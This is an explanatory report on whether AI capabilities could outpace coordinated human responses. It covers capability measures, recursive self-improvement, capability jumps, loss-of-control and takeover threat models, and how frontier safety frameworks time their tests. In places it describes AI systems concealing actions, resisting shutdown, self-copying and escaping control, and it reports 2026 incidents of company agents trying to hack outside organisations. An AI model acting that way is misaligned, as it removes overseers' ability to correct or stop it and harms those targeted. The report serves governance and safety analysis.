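# Could AI advance faster than people can coordinate a response?

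## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could advance faster than people can coordinate a response is a question in AI governance, the study of how companies, states and international bodies steer and limit the development of AI. The question compares how fast AI systems gain abilities that could endanger people with how fast people notice, agree on what to do and do it. Worry about losing control of machines is as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by over 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. That worry now extends to the pace of AI development. The chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the United Nations Security Council that the technology could move too fast for people to follow it or step in. *Handoff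 at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) presents his remark alongside similar warnings from the rival company Anthropic.

### Models, agents and two ways to measure them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most models today learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Developers add other software to a model to make an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term *AI agent* for a system that can use tools, take actions on a computer and delegate tasks in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. For example, a system that is told to find out why a website is slow, and then reads the logs, edits the code and tests the repair, is an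 agent, while a chatbot that drafts an email on request hardly counts. Companies use their most capable agents in their own research before outsiders see them, which affects who can notice a problem.

Two measures of progress recur in the debate. The *time horizon* comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times each. From the results METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

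p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a and b are fitted separately for each agent, and the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is e^(a/b). METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the agent usually finishes them several times faster, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not mean that the agent can do everything a professional does in two hours. The tasks are tidy, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for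 an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Doublings are therefore not equally difficult, which affects how to read the frequently cited figure that horizons double about every four months. METR warned in 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it released an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

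The other measure is a combined capability index. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. If some models took both of two benchmarks, the difficulties of those benchmarks can go on the same scale, even though no model took every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics.

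An index value has no natural unit. Epoch's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between them. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no single ranking of difficulty can account for benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models. Because the index is an average, it could also change fairly smoothly while one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, rose sharply.

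### Self-improvement, misalignment and loss of control

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces their more capable successors. Some writers, including Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reserve the term for the end state, in which agents design and develop their successors autonomously. In the broader sense, it is a matter of degree. Better systems speed up research, which produces better systems sooner. If this loop compressed years of AI progress into months or less, many writers would call the result an *intelligence explosion*.

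The loop's speedup depends on what people still do by hand. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in almost no time. The remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the process can run at most ten times faster. If the share rises to 99%, the limit is a hundred times. The last steps people do therefore slow the process most, and a company in a race has the strongest motive to take people out of those steps, which include reviewing results and authorising the next system. The formula assumes that research divides cleanly into stages, and it doesn't account for whether new ideas get harder to find.

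Bengio and colleagues define *misalignment* as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has experiences. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want, such as answers that convince a human judge, and get a system that is better at convincing than at being right. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A misaligned system that can do little is a nuisance, but the worry is about systems that can conceal what they do, resist shutdown or copy themselves to other computers.

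*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ slightly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, found no common and clear definition in the literature, so it distinguishes degrees of loss of control. It calls the loss "bounded" when an event does serious damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Pistillo and colleagues put the incidents of 2026, in which AI companies' agents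 tried to hack outside organisations, in this class. Below, "loss of control" without a qualifier has the stricter meaning that Bengio and colleagues give it.

People can also lose control without an AI seizing it. Bengio and colleagues call it *passive* loss of control when people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own authority becomes nominal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

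In this report, the opponent may be an AI system, or a group of them, acting against people, or it may be a person, company or government using AI against other people. If a regime kept power with the help of perfectly obedient AI, that would not be a case of lost control, since the systems would be doing what their owner wanted, but everyone else might have lost any means of resisting. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this human takeover and distinguish it from AI takeover. The two can mix, because someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that it ought to be free. The distinction matters most when discussing threats, because a government needs officials, soldiers and suppliers, who may refuse, while an AI system needs chips, electricity and whoever maintains them, and it is far less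 clear whether anybody could bargain with it.

### Who could respond

A *collective response* is an action that several people or organisations have to decide on and carry out together against a danger from AI. It can happen at four levels.

A single company can stop training a model, withhold it from release or cut its agents' access to the internet. It can decide this alone, though its managers, engineers and investors may need to agree, and the decision binds no one else. An industry can act when several companies adopt the same limits, pause together or admit outside inspectors. As long as few firms can build frontier models, such an agreement covers most of the danger, but no firm can force another to join or stay.

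A state can compel companies that would not cooperate voluntarily, but only within its borders. In the United States, two proposed laws, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries exercise emergency powers over AI. For a danger that any of several countries could produce, the remaining level of coordination is an agreement among states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two things such an agreement might involve: a *Halt*, which is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, and an *Off Switch*, which is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a halt possible on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an eventual halt, but someone who opposes a halt could still want the ability to call one. The paper also describes a world in which states hold each other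 back by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. That standoff might slow AI down, but it would not be a joint decision.

Decisions made at higher levels cover more AI developers but take longer to reach. An executive can stop a company's training run in an afternoon, but a run at another company would continue. A treaty could stop both, but many more people would have to agree to it first.

### The argument

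The case for thinking that people may respond too late has four premises.

1. AI capabilities that matter for overpowering or replacing people can rise faster than people decide.
2. The stage that would have warned people may be skipped: it may not occur, or nobody may notice it.
3. Rivalry and ignorance delay agreement.
4. The fallback, refusing to work or cooperate, weakens as people become replaceable.

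Therefore a collective response may come too late.

The opening premise is about relative speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if everything in history had run ten times faster, the same events would have happened sooner. Problems arise when technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and official timetables do not. The two suggest imagining that the past century's technical change arrived on schedule while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Someone could therefore accept that AI is advancing quickly but deny that the gap between technology and human decisions will widen, for example because AI advisers will speed up decisions too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help, but think human brains and institutional schedules will remain a bottleneck. The premise also combines the ability to replace most office workers with the ability to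 overpower people, though a system could have the first without the second.

Warning matters because institutions commonly learn from accidents and near misses, which they could not do if the second premise holds. The third premise involves two obstacles that require different evidence. Rivals may both see a danger and keep going because neither trusts the other to stop. Or they may not see the danger, or not know that the other side sees it. Refusal to work or cooperate is a fallback because the people who withdraw their labour do not need the rivals to agree first. If engineers, chip suppliers or civil servants can stop a project by walking out, a deadlock among its leaders is less dangerous. Once machines can do their work, a walkout disrupts the project less.

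The conclusion and, in effect, the four premises are claims about what may happen, so they don't establish how likely it is. The conclusion also doesn't need every premise to hold, since sufficiently fast progress could outrun a response even after a clear warning and with rivals on good terms. The premises are not independent, because faster progress leaves less time to notice a warning, and the same progress that makes a system dangerous may make workers easier to replace.

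### Slow, blocked and impossible

Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish between a response that is slow, one that is blocked, and one that has become impossible. Two quantities help to separate these cases. The *response window* is the time between the first evidence people could act on and the point after which acting no longer works. *Response time* is how long people take to detect the problem, agree on an action and carry it out. A response succeeds only if the response time is shorter than the window.

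A *slow* response is under way but needs more time than the window allows. If the window is twelve months and a legislature needs eighteen to pass and enforce a law, the law comes too late, even though nobody opposed it. Preparation helps because drafting emergency powers in advance, or building something like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, gets some of the work done before the window opens.

A response is *blocked* if the parties would not complete it however much time they had. For example, two companies might each be willing to stop if the other did, but neither can check whether the other has stopped. Another year would not help them, but a reliable way to inspect each other's computers might solve the problem in a week. An Off Switch would not by itself unblock a response, because its designers assume that the political will to use it comes from elsewhere.

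A response has become *impossible* when people no longer have the means to carry it out, however willing or quick they are. Copies of a dangerous system might be running on machines that nobody can find, or a government might no longer need anyone who could restrain it by refusing to cooperate. A response that is impossible for a company may still be possible for a state. A company that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, but a state might still control the large data centres where people would run them.

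Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The time a parliament takes to pass a bill shows little about whether rival powers could reach a deal under pressure, and a failed treaty does not show that the chance has gone for good. The claims are connected in one direction, since a response that stays blocked for long enough becomes impossible. That is an argument for acting early, but doing so carries its own risk, which Bengio and colleagues describe as part of an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act before the facts are in may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder because nobody can be sure beforehand when it will be too late to respond.

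## Capability jumps: what counts as one, and whether AI progress has them

The premise that AI can outpace human decisions is most plausible if AI's abilities improve in jumps. A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. Its size is the time the same rise would have taken at the earlier rate. If a model reaches a level this March that the trend would have reached next March, the jump is one year. Measuring jumps in time makes it possible to compare progress in things that have no common unit, such as bridge spans and chess ratings. It also shows how much preparation time people lose if they planned around the trend.

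### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers picked inventions that seemed likely to be breakthroughs, chose something measurable about each, and collected the record values over time. They then worked out how far each new record lay ahead of the trend:

jump = (new record − last record) / past progress per year − years since the last record

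In their example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year when a new development took it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years of progress at that rate. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the jump is d × log₂ k, where d is the doubling time and k is the new result divided by what the trend predicted.

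AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. It called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value was not a plausible continuation of it. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

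Some famous breakthroughs were not jumps by this measure. Penicillin did not put American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the present AI boom, was not ten years ahead either when AI Impacts compared its error rate with the two previous years of the same competition. The rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper limit. Even so, the average trend had only one large, robust jump per thousand years.

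Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure and the curve fitted to past progress. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but did not clearly improve energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising. Both problems affect AI, whose measures are new and may follow any of several curves.

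### Fast growth and threshold effects

A steeper trend is different from a jump. AI Impacts found that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Forecasters can adjust to a steeper trend once they notice it, but a jump is over before they can adjust. A steeper trend still builds up a lead, because progress at k times the old rate for t years puts a field (k − 1) × t years ahead of the old trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute, a measure of AI inputs, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would put AI four years ahead of the old trend.

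AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a jump is too coarse for a field that moves this quickly. At recent rates, ten years of progress would add about 150 points to Epoch's index, or make the time horizon a billion times longer. Few people would dispute that a rise that size was a jump, but much smaller ones could disrupt a government's plans, so it makes more sense to measure AI jumps in months of progress.

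A *threshold effect* is a sudden change in outcomes that comes from a gradual change in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps | Steps it can string together half the time |
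|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |

At 90% reliability per step, the agent is useless for this job, and at 99% it finishes more often than not. The same progress looks like a rise of nine percentage points if you track reliability per step, but like a jump if you track finished jobs. The last column gives the number of steps an agent can complete in a row half the time. This is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. Steady progress against errors therefore makes the length of task an agent can do double at a steady pace, but its success rate on any task of fixed length changes suddenly. METR's time horizon measures length, so it can rise smoothly while agents suddenly become able to do one job after another.

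The effect is less sharp on real tasks, because agents can repair mistakes and some long tasks are easier than others. In the 50-step model, the task length that an agent manages half the time is always about three times the length it manages 80% of the time. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% length was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% length was 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly eleven, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Success falls more slowly with length than the 50-step model implies, so the same gain in ability changes outcomes less abruptly. The gap also means that a system can do impressive things long before it is reliable.

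### Four measures of current progress

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, in September 2026. Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, some 90% faster than before. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated around the time in 2024 when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024, so the index shows that progress sped up and stayed fast but did not jump.

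METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates are mostly around four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of compute spending.

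It is hard to tell whether there was also a jump, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. When METR evaluated it in March 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's index score into an estimated time horizon of 87 hours, or 2.86 doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6. If that is right, Mythos Preview was a jump of about six months, but the estimate is not based on tests of tasks that long. The horizons are therefore evidence of fast growth, perhaps with one modest jump that METR could not confirm at the time.

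ARC-AGI-3 has the most dramatic numbers. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best frontier model 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (Astra's 99.9% on the same day came from a setup with features that OpenAI designed, so it is not comparable with the earlier scores.)

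This can't be counted as a jump because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. It looks more like a threshold effect. Treated as chances of success, the scores give odds of about 0.005 to 1 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in early September. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods. Three scores cannot establish a trend, but these are what we would expect if an underlying skill improved very quickly and fairly evenly while the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Epoch's much broader index rose at its usual rate over the same months, which is evidence against a general leap in ability.

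Hacking skill comes closest to a jump. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models had exceeded the trends in its cyber results. At first, a jump and a shift to a faster rate of progress would both look like this, and only results from later models can show which it was. The models may also be only slightly ahead of schedule. If an ability doubles every four months, a result twice as high as predicted is only four months early. Part of the excess may also be a threshold effect, because breaking into a network takes many steps that all have to work.

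### The dispute over sudden and gradual progress

People argued about jumps long before they had these measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to become powerful suddenly. In 2021 he debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* recounts one of Yudkowsky's examples, the transition from chimpanzees to humans. Human and chimpanzee brains are closely related, but only humans build cities. Christiano held that before any AI transformed the world, a slightly worse one would already have changed it a great deal. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "gradual" course would be fast, since a four-year doubling would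 be quicker than any in history.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines this argument and several others for expecting a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AI Impacts replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected for science or engineering, so it is weak evidence of how progress goes when developers aim at those skills directly. Language, which lets people pool what they know, may also explain more of human success than individual brains do. Another argument is that once a developer has one AGI, it can run thousands of copies at little cost. AI Impacts answers that thousands of copies of the previous, only slightly worse version would already be running. It finds none of the arguments convincing but considers the question open.

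The dispute returned in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI that learns to escape its developer, design viruses, manipulate people and do AI research, and then defeats humanity. MacAskill objected that language models have so far improved gradually, so such abilities are unlikely to appear with little warning. He allowed that events could still move fast, over months to years.

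The reply to MacAskill is that "gradual" and "sudden" may describe different quantities. Suppose a chess program gains 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Against an opponent rated 250 points higher, its expected score is 19%. If the opponent's rating stays the same, after ten years the program is 250 points ahead and its expected score is 81%, so a steady rise has turned it from the underdog into the favourite. Safety depends less on how intelligent an AI system is than on whether it can outwit the people guarding it, and steady gains in intelligence may
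 likewise give it the advantage over them.

The reply gives reason to doubt that smooth scores mean ample warning, but it does not show that every reversal is quick. In the chess example, the reversal takes ten years, and anyone who tracked the ratings could have predicted the date. The speed of a reversal depends on how fast the rating climbs and how sharply the odds change as it does. The ability to overpower people is different because nobody knows at what level the odds would turn, and there are no practice games to help find out.

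A takeover like the one in the story also needs several abilities at once. If they arrive separately, people can study the early ones while the others are still missing. But a longer wait for the last ability also gives the others more time to improve. It would be especially worrying if the last ability were AI research, since a system that had it could help strengthen all the others.

### Whether AI research by AI could produce jumps

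AI Impacts also considered the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It said this would not strictly be a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. It added that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate anything. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if, among other things, there were quantitative models that implied very fast growth. By 2026 economists and AI researchers had begun to produce such models.

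Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their model uses elasticities, which state by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, which is the elasticity e₁. They also make AI systems more capable (e₂), and more capable systems speed up research (e₃). Acceleration sustains itself if

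e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

With invented values of 0.3 for e₁, 0.5 for e₂ and 1 for e₃, the total (e₁ + e₂e₃) is 0.8, and growth slows down unless someone adds researchers or computers. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, e₃ rises to 2, the total rises to 1.3 and growth speeds up on its own. The loop therefore also has a threshold, at a total of one, and a steady rise in the usefulness of AI could push the total past it. A shortage of computing power, data or human judgement can then lower the elasticities, bring the total back below one and end the spurt.

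Using Epoch's index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would be self-sustaining if each extra point of capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, which would mean the loop has not reached that threshold. But they see signs that it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon. They add that AI might rapidly get better at improving scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at other work. The index would then rise alarmingly fast, but the acceleration would matter less for other work.

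Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach more dramatic numbers because they consider what would happen if AI took over research entirely. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. According to a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and the authors think copies of a capable enough system could add the equivalent of millions. The result depends on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each advance adds enough research capacity to more than make up for the next one being harder to find. Historical data from three branches of AI research give central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to Dong (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper. If research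 were fully automated and those returns held, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

If AI advanced at ten times the old rate, it would be 27 months ahead of the old trend after three months. Anyone who checked once a quarter would see a jump of more than two years, even though progress had not been abrupt on any single day. Legislatures and treaty bodies check less often than that, so for them, steady progress that is fast enough would look much the same as a jump.

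The two papers are compatible, since one concerns research in which people still do much of the work and the other assumes that they no longer do any. The difference between their conclusions depends on how the world moves from the first situation to the second. AI Impacts' reply to the copying argument suggests gradual change, with each generation of research agents replacing a slightly worse one that was already running in large numbers. Amdahl's law suggests a more abrupt change, because the last few tasks to be automated could matter more than all the earlier ones.

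The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to the test scores of unreleased models, data on computing use and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

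That puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its old trend, through a steeper slope rather than a jump. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could take Claude Mythos Preview for a single step up in otherwise normal progress, but that reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff said they used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have more than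 doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, since contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues rejected his conclusion.

Anthropic's own published estimates were below a doubling, with the technical documents for its models giving a speedup of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was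 speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a separate analysis from the company.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Still, METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would halt progress over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the study and was not confident.

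A doubling at Anthropic is also consistent with the steady pace of Epoch's index, which follows the best public model from any company. One developer can speed up internally, or catch up with its rivals, without changing the index much at first. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the industry total sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's own growth did. The doubling also doesn't mean that the loop now sustains itself in the sense Cunningham and colleagues define. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but their condition depends on what would happen if compute and staff stopped growing, and no frontier company has tried that.

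## Skipped steps: when no warning or test comes in between

Fast progress is most dangerous when it carries AI past a stage at which people had planned to act. That can happen in three ways. A system may pass a danger threshold between two tests, so nobody sees it getting close. A failure that people cannot correct may come before any survivable failure has warned them. Or AI systems may stop depending on people before people have used the leverage this dependence gives them. Avoiding one of these problems does not prevent the others, since a company could measure every threshold on time and still have no warning that a system has a hidden aim, and the public could get plenty of warnings and still not use its leverage.

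### Thresholds and the time between tests

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections the company needs once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
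| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

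OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that reaches High in cybersecurity or biology. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development and calls for a halt to that work until OpenAI has specified adequate ones.

This design assumes that a model will spend some time between the two levels. The framework makes this explicit for self-improvement, describing High as an "earlier milestone" by which OpenAI must have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require. If a model went from below High straight to Critical, the company would have to do all that work during a halt, while its rivals carried on. An earlier version also had Low and Medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its decisions, so there are now fewer named stages before Critical.

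How often a company must test to catch an intermediate stage depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every d months and tests come every g months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) between tests. With tests every six months, that factor is about 2.8 if the time horizon doubles every four months, and about 4.1 if it doubles every 89 days. A stage that spans a smaller increase than this can begin and end between two tests. In the 50-step model described earlier, an agent that finishes 7.7% of its jobs at one test would finish 40% of them six months later at the slower rate, and 54% at the faster one.

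A cautious company would therefore sound the alarm well before the danger point. If the danger starts at level T and safeguards take L months to build, the alarm level should be

T / 2^((g + L)/d)

Suppose the danger starts with tasks that take a person 40 hours, and safeguards take three months to build. With tests every six months, the alarm has to go off at 8.4 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or at 4.7 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Monthly tests would raise those levels to 20 and 15.5 hours. With a low alarm level, the company would restrict many systems that were nowhere near dangerous. More frequent testing also eventually stops helping much, because the safeguards still take three months to build.

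OpenAI's framework requires tests before the company releases a frontier model, before it uses a much more capable agent internally, and when an update brings unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI may also test a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training, if its forecasts suggest that the model could already be dangerous. These rules suit a field with frequent releases better than a fixed calendar would, but they leave gaps because a model can do more after its test, once people find better tools and instructions for it. OpenAI therefore treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company also wrote in a post on the framework that it can now sometimes improve models without a major new training run, so a schedule based on such runs would miss some gains.

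One of the framework's two signs of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This sign is late by design. After three months at five times the old rate, AI would already be a year ahead of the old trend. The other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, should come sooner, but people can dispute whether an agent is that good.

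### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are an example. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High, but OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold soon. The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, also fell short, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out.

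Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also rated High. On 7 August, after only a few days of new internal test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

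The step from High to Critical took 208 days. OpenAI had warnings and tests along the way, since it forecast the first threshold, measured several models between the two, and anticipated the second before release. It could not rule out High on 5 February and could not rule out Critical on 7 August, 183 days later. A company that tested only every six months, starting on 5 February, would have gone from possibly High to possibly Critical with no measurement in between.

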